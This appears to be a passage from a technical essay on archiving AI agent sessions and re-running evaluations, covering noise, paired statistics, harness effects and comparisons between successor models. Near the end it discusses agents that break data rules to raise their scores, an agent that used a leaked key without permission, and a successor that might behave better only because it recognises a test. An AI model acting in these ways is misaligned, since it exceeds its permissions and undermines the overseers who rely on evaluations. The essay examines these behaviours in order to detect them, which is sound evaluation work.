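The invented company can run the model-free check on all 2,000 of its samples. For the runs with the model, it could draw 300 at random and use the same 300 each time, plus a few newly drawn from the rest of the archive. The archivist will repair any faults she finds in the 300, so she needs the new samples to find out whether the rest of the archive has the same faults. A yearly test is a reasonable minimum. The company should also run one before it scraps any chips or serving software that the archive depends on, while it can still compare the old and new systems side by side.

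Every difference from the original setup goes into a log, including those that seem harmless. An entry for the training bug might look like this:

```yaml
sample: 2026-04-17-0832
test_date: 2027-04-19
baseline: {date: 2026-04-17, started: 5, crashed: 0, passed: 4}
restored: {started: 5, crashed: 1, passed: 3}
deviations:
  - {part: inference_stack, change: "newer chips",
     effect: "test-prompt probabilities within tolerance"}
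  - {part: environment, change: "certificate expired, clock set back",
     effect: "package server stub works again"}
```

### Why the text doesn't have to match

Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus collected 60,000 runs of coding agents on 500 programming tasks for *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026). Two runs of the same agent on the same task usually diverged within the first 1% of the text. For one model, DeepSWE-preview, the median position of the first difference was the 5th token at its usual temperature and the 56th at temperature zero.

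An archivist who required identical text would reject almost every restoration, including perfect ones. In one pair of runs at temperature zero, a Qwen model wrote the same 93 tokens, then continued with "Let me search" in one run and "Let me check" in the other. In the first run, the model looked in a single file, put the new code in the wrong place and failed. In the second, it searched a whole directory and succeeded.

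Setting the temperature to zero can change what the test measures. DeepSWE-preview solved 31.4% of the tasks at its usual temperature and 20.4% at zero in the same harness. Stored files and recorded tool results should match exactly, as should the output of a model on a deterministic server with its original hardware and software. For agent runs on an ordinary server, the archivist should compare success rates, actions, costs and kinds of failure.

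Comparing how often the agent takes each action in the baseline and restored runs can reveal faults that don't show up in the success rate. For example, if the agent ran the repository's tests in 90% of the baseline runs but only 40% of the restored ones, the test command may be broken, even if the agent still solves most tasks without it.

Comparing the cost per run can also reveal faults that don't affect the quality of the work. In *Identical Runs, Different Results*, Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka (2026) had agents improve a program that predicts flight delays. At list prices, the same job with the same model cost $0.08 a run in one harness and $1.86 in Claude Code, mostly because the server reused much less of Claude Code's earlier input. A restored system with a broken cache could therefore produce equally good work at many times the price.

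The type of failure matters because a higher score can be a sign that an agent broke the rules. In 312 runs of the flight-delay task, ten agents broke the rules on using data, including the seven with the highest scores. Crashes also need their own count. If 15 of 300 restored runs crash and 165 succeed, the success rate is 55% with the crashes included and 57.9% without them. Masters, Liu and Albrecht (2026), in *Rollout Cards*, examined 50 popular repositories for training and evaluating models and found none that reported the number of failed, errored or skipped runs beside the main score.

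### Measuring the noise floor

The noise floor is the variation in results when the same model repeats the same task under the same conditions. The archivist can estimate it from the repeated runs of each sample. If a sample succeeds in s of k runs, the estimated variance of one run is:

s(k − s) / (k(k − 1))

A sample that succeeds in three of five runs has an estimated variance of 0.3, while one that always succeeds or always fails has an estimated variance of zero. If the average variance over n samples is v, the success rate in one pass through all of them has a standard deviation of √(v/n). Wang (2025) explains in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* that this kind of question-level estimate is more accurate than the standard deviation of a few total scores.

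Random variation in an agent's success rate between sessions can be much smaller than the binomial formula suggests. *Contain, Conform, Compare (Extended Version)* (2026) reports two sessions in which a small coding agent attempted 128 tasks four times each. It succeeded in 103 of 512 runs in one session and 97 in the other. Over all eight attempts, the agent never solved 83 of the tasks and always solved 10, so all the variation came from the other 35. The standard deviation of a session's success rate was 1.01 percentage points, compared with 1.75 from the binomial formula, which assumes that every task is equally hard.

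The noise floor, or how much results vary between identical runs, depends on both the model and the samples. In *AgentLens* (2026), half of 32 test cases gave mixed results over five runs of a mid-range model. In *cua-speedrun* (2026), GPT-6 Astra fully solved 42 of 50 desktop tasks in all five runs and six in none, and only the other two varied. An archivist therefore can't assume that a noise floor measured on another benchmark applies to their own archive.

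The number of runs needed depends on the smallest difference the evaluator wants to detect. For an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of δ at the 5% significance level, each system needs about 15.7 × (σ/δ)² runs through the whole set, where σ is the standard deviation of a single run's score. Bjarnason and colleagues found a median σ of 1.5 points. At that σ, each system needs 9 runs to detect a difference of 2 points and 36 to detect a difference of 1 point.

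A few runs give only a very rough estimate of an agent's success rate on an individual sample. If the agent fixes the training bug in four of five runs, its true success rate could be anywhere from about 28% to 99%. Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka estimated that telling their agents apart on the single flight-delay task would take roughly 39 to 113 runs of each agent.

### A drop from 62% to 55%

Suppose the original model solved 186 of the 300 samples, or 62%, when the archivist saved them, and solves 165, or 55%, a year later. If the two sets of runs are independent, the standard error of the difference is:

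√(0.62 × 0.38 / 300 + 0.55 × 0.45 / 300) ≈ 0.040

The drop of 7 points is about 1.7 standard errors. The 95% interval runs from a drop of 15 points to a rise of 1, so the result is inconclusive.

But both tests used the same samples, and the archivist can compare them one by one. Suppose 45 samples went from success to failure and 24 went from failure to success, while the other 231 had the same result both times. The standard error then depends mainly on the 69 that changed:

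√(45 + 24 − (45 − 24)² / 300) / 300 ≈ 0.027

The same drop is now 2.6 standard errors, which is fairly strong evidence that something has changed. Pairing helps because it removes the differences in difficulty between samples.

If each pass through the samples contributes equally to the paired standard error, one pass has a standard deviation of about 1.9 points. Averaging five passes reduces this remaining noise to about 0.9 points. The table is based on the observed drop staying at 7 points.

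| Comparison | Standard error | Size of the drop in standard errors |
|---|---|---|
| One pass each, treated as independent | 4.0 points | 1.7 |
| One pass each, paired | 2.7 points | 2.6 |
| One pass when saved, five when restored, paired | 2.1 points | 3.3 |
| Five passes each, paired | 1.2 points | 5.7 |

If the archivist made only one pass when she saved the samples, the standard error cannot fall below 1.9 points, however many times she runs the restored model. She should make the extra passes at the start, because she may not be able to later.

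Wang gives a similar example for HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems. Two models that each solve about half of the problems must differ by about 11 percentage points to be distinguishable in an unpaired comparison of single runs. With pairing and averaging, 2 to 4 percentage points are enough.

The archivist should decide in advance how large a drop in score is tolerable, then check that the confidence interval excludes any larger drop. Finding no statistically significant drop isn't enough, because with very few runs a drop would almost never be significant. With five runs each of the original and restored sample sets and no observed difference, the interval would extend about 2.4 points either side of zero.

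### Finding the part that changed

Most parts of the archive can be checked without running the agent again, so it makes sense to start there.

| Part | Check | Sign of a fault |
|---|---|---|
| Grader | Grade the saved outputs and the reference solution again | Different grades |
| Web record | Send the recorded searches and page requests to the replay software | Text with a different hash |
| Harness | Repeat the recorded commands in the restored container, and rebuild the saved requests to the model | Different command results or prompts |
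| Weights | Recompute the hash of the files | A different hash |
| Serving software | Run the test prompts stored with the weights | Probabilities that differ by more than rounding explains |

The grader is a good place to start because its results should hardly vary. When Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka retrained some of the prediction models their agents had delivered, the scores matched the originals to within about 0.0002. Scores from separate agent runs typically varied about fifty times as much. If a grade does change, the cause may be the machine or a revised answer key. *Re-executing Coding-Agent Evaluations* (2026) separates these causes by rerunning a fixed set of patches, so the model that wrote them can't affect the result.

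If every check passes but the success rate is still low, the archivist has to run the agent. She starts with the last setup that worked and replaces one part at a time with its restored copy, in this order: weights, serving software, harness, web record and grader. After each change, she runs the 300 samples several times. If the rate stays near 62% with the restored weights and serving software but falls to 55% with the restored harness, the harness is the likely cause. She can confirm this by putting the old harness back and checking whether the rate recovers.

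It is important to average the runs after each change, because an archivist who stops at the first good result could easily mistake a lucky run for a successful repair. *When Agents Fail* (2026) reports four runs for each of 76 combinations of model, harness and benchmark. For one combination, the best-of-four score was 19.4 points above the average.

Some faults appear only when two parts are used together, like the length limit that mattered only when OpenCode ran a model that wrote very long responses. If no single replacement lowers the success rate, the next step is to replace parts in pairs.

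### Recomputing, re-judging and revisiting the web

Published results can also reproduce at one level but not another. *LongSearchEval* (Liu, Li and Tan, 2026) tested 16 models on 100 web-search tasks, running each model once per task. An AI judge wrote a list of requirements for each run and checked the answers against the pages the agent had cited. The paper distinguishes three ways to reproduce its results.

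The most limited check is to recompute the scores from the saved requirements and verdicts. The scores should not change if all the records come from the same frozen version. The scoring rule also needs to be saved, since Masters and colleagues shifted some benchmark scores by up to 20.9 points by changing only the rule they applied to saved outputs. LongSearchEval's public repository contains the main code and representative samples, so outsiders may not be able to recompute every score.

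Running the AI judge again can change the verdicts, because the provider may have updated the model, the prompts or their formatting may differ, and the server's output may vary. The judge's saved output includes 16 lists of requirements for each task, one per model tested, and no two lists for the same task were identical. All 16 lists gave the same number of required answers for 87 of the 100 tasks, but the same number of strict conditions for only one task, so a new list could change which answers count as correct.

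Revisiting the cited pages adds another risk, because they may have changed, moved, disappeared or become blocked. A correct answer could then fail because its evidence is gone, and a wrong one could pass because someone has since updated the page.

None of these methods runs the search agents again. Each model attempted each task only once, so the results don't show how much an agent's score would vary between runs. GPT-6.1-Sol scored 2.9 points higher than GPT-6-Luna-Pro (95% interval −5.7 to +12.0), but that interval reflects only the choice of tasks.

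### Attempts to reproduce published results

Readers often can't tell why two papers report different scores for the same model on the same benchmark, a problem that prompted *What Twelve LLM Agent Benchmark Papers Disclose About Themselves* (2026). Counts of attempts to reproduce agent results are harder to find. The closest is in *Reflections on the Reproducibility of Commercial LLM Performance in Empirical Software Engineering* (Angermeir, Amougou et al., 2025), which examined 85 studies from two 2024 conferences. Of the 69 that used OpenAI's models, 18 seemed to have usable code and data, and only five could be run. Those five covered tasks such as translating code and parsing logs, not long agent sessions.

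The team repeated each of the five studies up to 30 times and checked whether the published values fell within the middle 95% of the new results. No study reproduced fully, two reproduced partly and three did not reproduce. In one of the failures, the published success rate for translating Python code was 79.9%, but the middle 95% of the new results ran from 45.6% to 55.3%. The original paper had named the model only as GPT-4, so the team may have tested a different version.

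A study with noisy results can also pass the check too easily. For one method of detecting security flaws, precision ranged from 50% to 82% over the 30 repetitions. The published figure of 75.2% fell within the interval, but many other figures would have too.

Missing files and conflicting software versions were the most common obstacles, each affecting six of the 18 studies. Faulty code and retired models each affected five. An archive of the kind described here would prevent most of these problems, but *RECLAIM* (2026) suggests that having the materials is not always enough. When AI agents tried to reproduce machine-learning papers that came with code, data and weights, the best agent succeeded with 41% of them, though some failures may be due to the agents rather than the materials.

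Angermeir and colleagues also looked at studies that had earned a "reusable" badge, which conference reviewers award after checking the code and data. About a year later, half did not meet the badge's requirements. Some may never have met them, and nobody can tell which without a test result from the day the authors deposited the files.

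## Comparing successor models on old samples

Once an evaluator knows that the old model still performs as it did when the archivist saved it, she can compare it with a successor. With the training bug, she can regrade the old agent's work with a better grader, run the old model on a test written later, give the successor the whole bug to fix, or let the successor take over partway through the old session.

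| Design | What the evaluator needs | What she can conclude |
|---|---|---|
| New grader on old transcripts | Saved transcripts and outcomes, the old grades and the new grader | How good the old work was by today's standards |
| Old model on a new test | The old weights and inference stack, a harness and the new test | How far apart the old and new models are on that test |
| Successor on the whole old task | The task, development context, harness and grader, and several runs of each model | Whether the successor does this kind of work better under the saved conditions |
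| Successor from a decision point | The transcript up to that point, and either a judge or an environment in which to carry out the next step | Whether the successor chooses better next steps in situations that others created |

Anthropic now uses a Claude reviewer to check proposed changes to its code before they merge. The company calculated that this reviewer would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on claude.ai, its chat service. This suggests that a current model can find faults the old review process missed, but not that it would have avoided them when writing the code. The figure also covers only bugs that caused incidents. A reviewer that objected to every change would have caught all of them, so an evaluator would want to know how often the Claude reviewer objects to harmless changes.

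Running old models on a new test extends a series of scores backwards, as METR did when it re-estimated 14 older models on its enlarged set of tasks. However, people usually write new tests to challenge current models, and an old model may fail every task. If it fails all 60 tasks in a test, its true success rate could be anything up to about 5%, so a successor's 40% could be eight times as high or hundreds of times as high. Adding a few tasks that the old model can do would make the comparison much more informative. Old samples have the opposite problem, because a successor may solve nearly all of them. The evaluator can still compare cost, time and the number of mistakes along the way. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), an update from METR, warns that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure.

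Anthropic repeats one whole-task test with every model it releases. The model receives code that trains a small AI model and has to make it run as fast as possible while passing the same correctness checks. Claude Opus 4 averaged a speedup of about 3 times in May 2025, and Mythos Preview reached about 52 times in April 2026. A skilled researcher would need four to eight hours to reach 4 times. Anthropic warns against reading much into the multiples, which depend on how much room for improvement the starting code leaves. The results are useful for comparing models because the task and the measure of success stayed the same.

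Archived sessions are usually harder to replay than that, because a person took part in them. Suppose the engineer told the original agent, after ten minutes, to stop looking at the optimiser and check the data loader. If the evaluator sends the same message at the same point, the successor may already be checking the loader. If she leaves the message out, the successor gets less help than the original agent did. She could also have another model play the engineer, with instructions based on what the engineer knew at the time. Whichever she chooses, she should rerun the old model under the same conditions and compare the successor with those runs, since the original session involved a different kind of help.

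### Anthropic's next-step experiment

Anthropic's comparison of next research steps is an example of continuing from a decision point. Each of its 129 moments came just before a researcher took a detour in a session that later got back on track. Sessions that never got back on track would be excluded, so the sample probably leaves out the worst mistakes.

Nine Claude models, from Claude 3 Haiku to Mythos Preview, proposed a next step at each moment, and a separate Claude that knew how the session had ended compared each proposal with the researcher's next step. Anthropic also estimated the highest score a model could realistically reach by giving a model the whole session and having it write an "ideal" answer.

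The headline result rose from 51% for Opus 4.5, Anthropic's best model in November 2025, to 64% for Mythos Preview, its best in April 2026. Both models were tested on the same 129 moments, all from sessions held between those dates, so the rise reflects a difference between the models rather than a change in the test. It doesn't mean that Claude now makes better decisions than Anthropic's researchers 64% of the time, because the company deliberately chose moments when the researcher's decision had room for improvement.

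With 129 moments, the difference of 13 percentage points has a standard error of about 6 points if the two sets of verdicts are independent, so the 95% interval runs from about 1 point to 25. Pairing the verdicts could narrow this. For example, if Mythos Preview won 30 moments that Opus 4.5 lost, and lost 13 that Opus 4.5 won, the standard error would be about 5 points. Neither calculation allows for mistakes by the judge, or for several moments coming from the same researcher or project. Anthropic's description of the result as "an early signal" seems about right.

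### Separating the model from its harness

When a company replaces its model, it often changes the harness too. An evaluator could therefore run the old model and its successor on the same samples, each in both the old and new harnesses.

| | Old harness | New harness | Gain from the new harness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old model | 40% | 52% | 12 points |
| Successor | 58% | 75% | 17 points |
| Gain from the successor | 18 points | 23 points | |

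From the old model in the old harness to the successor in the new one, the success rate rises by 35 points. Changing only the model would have added 18 of these and changing only the harness 12. The remaining 5 points are the interaction, the extra gain from changing both:

75 − 58 − 52 + 40 = 5

An interaction like this could arise if the new harness lets an agent run several experiments at once and only the successor is good at planning them. It can't be attributed to the model or the harness alone. Some evaluators would split it equally, giving the model 20.5 points and the harness 14.5, but reporting all four success rates is clearer.

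The size of an interaction also depends on how the evaluator measures gains. The new harness raises the old model's success rate from 40% to 52% and the successor's from 58% to 75%. The successor gains more in percentage points (17 versus 12), but the interaction almost disappears when gains are measured as proportions, because the successor has 29% more successes and the old model 30% more. Someone estimating how many more bugs the company will fix should use points, but anyone claiming that the successor is especially good at using the new harness should explain why points are the right measure for that claim.

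Interactions are hard to estimate because they combine the noise in all four success rates. With 300 independent runs in each cell, the standard error of the interaction is about 5.5 points, larger than the interaction itself. The 18-point gain from the successor in the old harness has a standard error of only 4 points. Detecting a 5-point interaction with 80% probability would take about 2,900 independent runs per cell. Pairing the samples should reduce that number, and the noise floor from the restoration tests would show by how much.

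A company that kept only its old scores would have the 40% and the 75%, and might credit the new model with all 35 points. If it had also kept the old harness but not the old weights, it could run the successor in that harness and measure the 58%. That would attribute 18 points to changing the model first and 17 to then changing the harness, but the 17 would include the interaction between the two changes. Separating out the interaction requires the fourth score, which the company can measure only if it can run the old model in the new harness.

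### METR's estimate of Anthropic's acceleration

Measuring the speed of progress also requires trustworthy old scores. In its November 2026 assessment, METR estimated how much faster Anthropic's models are improving than before. It had the equivalent of roughly 2.5 full-time staff at the company for about eleven weeks, from mid-August to late October, according to Bot Mutiny's news report *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). The team held about 15 interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, training compute, staffing and the use of AI. METR took no payment, but Anthropic supplied free tokens, which METR used mostly to analyse data.

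Anthropic could refuse individual requests. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) adds that METR neither asked for nor received access to the unreleased models and had to rely on records of their scores.

The main estimate uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many benchmarks into one score. From October 2025, this score rose 1.9 times as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. The estimate includes unreleased models, and Mowshowitz notes that an earlier estimate without the most recent ones was about 1.7. METR judged overall that progress on well-specified tasks had roughly doubled in speed, but it would not have been surprised by a figure near 1.3 or 3.

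The interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. When METR changed its assumptions about how task difficulty is distributed, the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of these alternatives fitted the data about equally well. When it included models from all developers, the estimate fell to 1.4. METR said this figure may be lower because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than other developers do.

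The difference between 1.4 and 1.9 matters because Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI". In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) summarises the threshold as capabilities progressing twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much, with AI plausibly the cause. Cotra, who works at METR but not on this project, thinks Anthropic has already crossed it. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from the company's July models were low, but considers it plausible that those models had crossed the company's early warning threshold.

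#### Doubts that old models could reduce

Runnable copies of the earlier Claude models would help most with the doubt about their scores. Suppose the index rose by 15 points in the 19 months to October 2025 and by 18 points in the next 12. These invented figures give the same ratio as METR's main estimate:

(18 / 12) / (15 / 19) = 1.9

Suppose an evaluator reruns the October 2025 model with the settings and harness that Anthropic uses for its current models, and finds that it should have scored 3 points higher. The index would then have risen by 18 points before October 2025 and by only 15 afterwards, and the ratio would drop to 1.3. If the March 2024 model should also have scored 3 points higher, the earlier gain would still be 15 points and the ratio would be 1.6. METR's estimate uses many models, so correcting one of them would matter less. But the example shows why scores from around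 the start of the supposed acceleration are the most important to check. If the old models scored the same as before, it would be more likely that the explanation is Anthropic tuning less to benchmarks.

Old weights would also let outsiders check the scores of models that Anthropic never released, if the company kept those weights and let evaluators run them. METR's evidence mostly concerns tasks with clear answers, and Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, considers it unclear how well the findings apply to more complex work. Running old and new models on archived sessions could help address this limitation. If a later model led by as much on a random sample of real research sessions as on the benchmarks, that would be some evidence that the findings do apply.

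The range from 1.1 to 2.9 would be harder to narrow. More results from old models would show more precisely which tasks are harder than others, but not how much harder. An index needs a rule for whether going from easy to medium tasks counts as the same amount of progress as going from medium to hard ones. Different rules can fit the same results but give different speeds.

#### Doubts that would remain

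METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the acceleration by October 2026, with other causes playing a larger part in late 2025. (This is a different quantity from the share of research that Claude leads in Anthropic's R&D Automation Index.) Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, puts AI's share below 50%, because a company whose researchers get more done has a reason to give them more computing power for experiments. His calculation uses a model in which L is research labour, from people and AI together, and C is the computing power available for experiments:

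progress ∝ L^0.55 × C^0.45

If labour and computing power both double, progress doubles too, and computing power accounts for 45% of the increase on a logarithmic scale. Without extra computing power, labour would have to increase about 3.5-fold to double progress.

An archive of models can't show which of these happened. Anthropic could ask some researchers, chosen at random, to work with last year's model for a few weeks and see how much less they achieve. That would measure what the newer model adds to their labour. Working out how much each factor contributed to the company's progress would still require records of its experiments and a model of how labour and computing power combine.

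Old weights also wouldn't replace the evidence that Anthropic redacted. According to Bot Mutiny, this evidence included important intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Cotra notes that METR's reasons for crediting AI with most of the continuing acceleration are also redacted. In the public version of its August risk report, Anthropic wrote that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa reports that the private version had a central estimate just below 2, and that METR calculated 1.97 from one of its indicators. A reader of the public version couldn't have learned how close to 2 the company's estimate was by running old models.

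### Loss histories

OpenAI and Anthropic have both published long histories of a simpler measure, their models' pretraining loss. OpenAI's goes back to GPT-3.5, and Kaplan (2026) responded with Anthropic's in December 2026, in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. The loss is the average of −ln(p), where p is the probability the model gave to each token that actually came next. Developers often express it as perplexity, which is e raised to the power of the loss. A loss of 0.7 is a perplexity of about 2, so the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing between two equally likely tokens.

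OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wants developers to use the measure to set shared limits on how fast they advance. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes him acknowledging that the figures help competitors but arguing that shared safety measures are more urgent.

A company can produce a history of its models' losses by collecting the values its engineers recorded at the time or by running every old model again on the same text. Readers who use the curves as a record of progress need to know which method the company used, because recorded losses may come from different texts and tokenizers. For example, if an old model has a loss of 0.8 nats per token and its tokens average 4 bytes, while a new model has a loss of 0.9 and its tokens average 5 bytes, the new model predicts the text better despite its higher loss per token. Dividing each loss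 by ln 2 and by the average number of bytes per token gives 0.29 bits per byte for the old model and 0.26 for the new one.

In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), OpenAI measures loss on its own code. If all of that code is recent, OpenAI must have run GPT-3.5's base model again, and part of the old model's disadvantage comes from code that uses libraries it had never seen. If each model was instead tested on code from its own time, the models were tested on different text, some of which may be easier to predict. METR calculated from these data that loss has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than it did from 2022 through 2025, a ratio that depends on the old measurements as much as on the recent ones.

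Running an old model again for this purpose requires its base weights, which are the weights from the end of pretraining. The released weights can't replace them because developers train models further with reinforcement learning before release. Anthropic's promise to preserve the models it releases or uses significantly doesn't obviously cover base weights, so an archivist who wants a continuous series has to deposit them separately. The archivist also needs a fixed set of text that the company keeps out of all future training.

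Researchers can use loss to compare models many generations apart without having to judge their answers. But loss can't show whether a successor would be better at finding the training bug, because agents learn much of that kind of skill in reinforcement learning. Kaplan also argues that loss is easy to game, and that a limit based on it would push developers towards more reinforcement learning.

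### Why a successor can look better or worse than it is

Even if the restored harness works perfectly, the comparison can be unfair because of the successor's training, the judge or the choice of samples.

#### Training on the archived sessions

Development sessions are attractive training data because they record difficult work and people's corrections of it. If the successor trained on the session with the training bug, it may have memorized the answer. The company can keep the archive out of its training data by giving the training team a list of hashes and putting a distinctive random string in every file, so that stray copies are easy to find. This excludes only 2,000 of the invented company's one million monthly sessions from training.

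This is harder with the merged fix, which is now in the company's code and may also appear in a colleague's report or the library's documentation. (A successor can also find these sources on the web during the test, but replay can prevent that.) To look for signs of exposure, the evaluator can add a second set of tasks, made from work that people did after the successor's training data ended. Suppose the old model solves 50% of each set, while the successor solves 72% of the archived samples and 64% of the fresh ones. The successor leads by 22 points on the archived samples and 14 on the fresh ones, so up to 8 points may come from having seen the answers. This check is imperfect because the old model may struggle with fresh tasks that use software it has never seen, which would exaggerate the successor's lead there and hide some of the exposure.

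#### Hindsight

In the next-step experiment, the judge knew that the researcher's choice had led to a detour. Nobody carried out the model's suggestion, so the judge had to imagine where it would have led. An untested idea can easily look better than one known to have failed. This probably affects all the models' scores similarly, so it casts more doubt on the claim that Opus 4.5 matched the researchers than on the 13-point difference between the models. But a model that lists five possible next steps is more likely to mention the one that turned out to be right.

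One remedy is to limit each model to a single step and add a second judge that sees only what was known at the time. The difference between the two judges' verdicts would show how much hindsight matters. If the environment can be restored, a better remedy is to carry out both models' steps and compare the results.

#### Choosing the difficult moments

Selecting moments when a person went wrong makes any alternative look good. Imagine a model exactly as good as the researchers. Each independently chooses a good step 70% of the time and a bad one 30% of the time, and the judge picks at random between two equally good or equally bad steps. At moments when the researcher chose badly, the model wins 85% of the comparisons:

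0.7 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.85

When the researcher chose well, the model can only tie or lose, and it scores 35%. Over all moments it scores 50%, as it should. A model with worse judgement than the researchers could therefore still score 64% on detours, and about 20% on the 127 moments when the researcher's step was already strong. Real decisions are more complicated, but the evaluator can avoid the problem by drawing decision points at random before anyone looks at what happened next. She can then study the detours as a separate group with its own weight.

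#### A beginning written by another model

A successor that takes over an old session inherits its predecessor's plan, half-finished edits and mistakes, but it may lack the private reasoning behind them, which some transcripts omit. The situation may be more familiar to a model from the same family as the original agent than to a competitor's model.

The evaluator can measure how much a model benefits from continuing its own work by letting each model continue sessions that the other began. Suppose that from the old model's beginnings, the old model succeeds 50% of the time and the successor 60%. From the successor's beginnings, the old model succeeds 52% of the time and the successor 68%. The successor leads by 10 points in the first case and 16 in the second, an average of 13. If both models benefit equally from familiarity, starting from its own work adds 3 points to each model's success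 rate. This check needs a restored environment, because the successor has to run on the whole task to produce its own beginnings. When that isn't possible, the evaluator can at least use decision points near the start of a session, before the old agent has made many decisions that constrain the rest of the work.

#### Graders that prefer their own output

Anthropic used Claude to compare Claude's suggestions with people's. The test on strong human moves was its check on the judge's bias, and it does rule out a judge that simply favours Claude every time. It can't rule out a milder preference. Suppose the judge wrongly gives Claude 10% of the comparisons that the human should have won. An observed win rate w then corresponds to a true rate of:

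(w − 0.10) / 0.90

Opus 4.5's figure falls from 51% to 46%, Mythos Preview's from 64% to 60%, and the figure for strong human moves from 20% to 11%. The difference between the two models hardly changes, but Opus 4.5 no longer beats the researchers more than half the time. A preference for newer models would be worse, because it would also inflate the difference between the two models, and the check on human moves wouldn't reveal it.

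It's best to use a grader that isn't a model, such as a test that checks whether the restarted run resumes at the right place in the data. When grading needs judgement, the evaluator can use model judges from several developers and have people grade a random part of the sample without knowing which model wrote each answer. Rewriting all the answers in one style helps hide which model wrote them, but it can also remove details that made one answer better. If the judges still disagree about which model is better, the evaluator should report each judge's result.

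#### Recognising an old session as a test

A successor model may detect that a session is old because the packages in its environment are years out of date, the engineer mentions a retired model as if it were new, or no web page is dated after April 2026. The evaluator can remove some clues by setting the clock to the original date and replacing error messages that mention an archive, but can't remove all of them without changing the task. A model with detailed knowledge of software history could date the session from the code alone.

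Whether the successor suspects a test matters most for the flagged sessions. Suppose the original agent found a leaked key and used it without permission, and the successor, in the same situation, leaves the key alone. The successor may be better behaved, or it may have recognised that it was being watched. Its written reasoning could show that it suspected a test, but if the reasoning doesn't mention one, that is only weak evidence that it suspected nothing.

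No known method rules out that a successor recognizes restored sessions as tests and behaves better in them. The evaluator can compare its behavior in old sessions with its behavior in current work of the same kind. If the successor misuses keys in 2% of current sessions where it finds one, but never in 300 such restored sessions, it can probably tell that the restored sessions are tests. With a true rate of 2%, the chance of seeing no misuse in 300 independent runs would be only about 0.2%. If the successor behaves equally well in both, the evaluator still can't be sure, because it may suspect that its current work is being monitored too.
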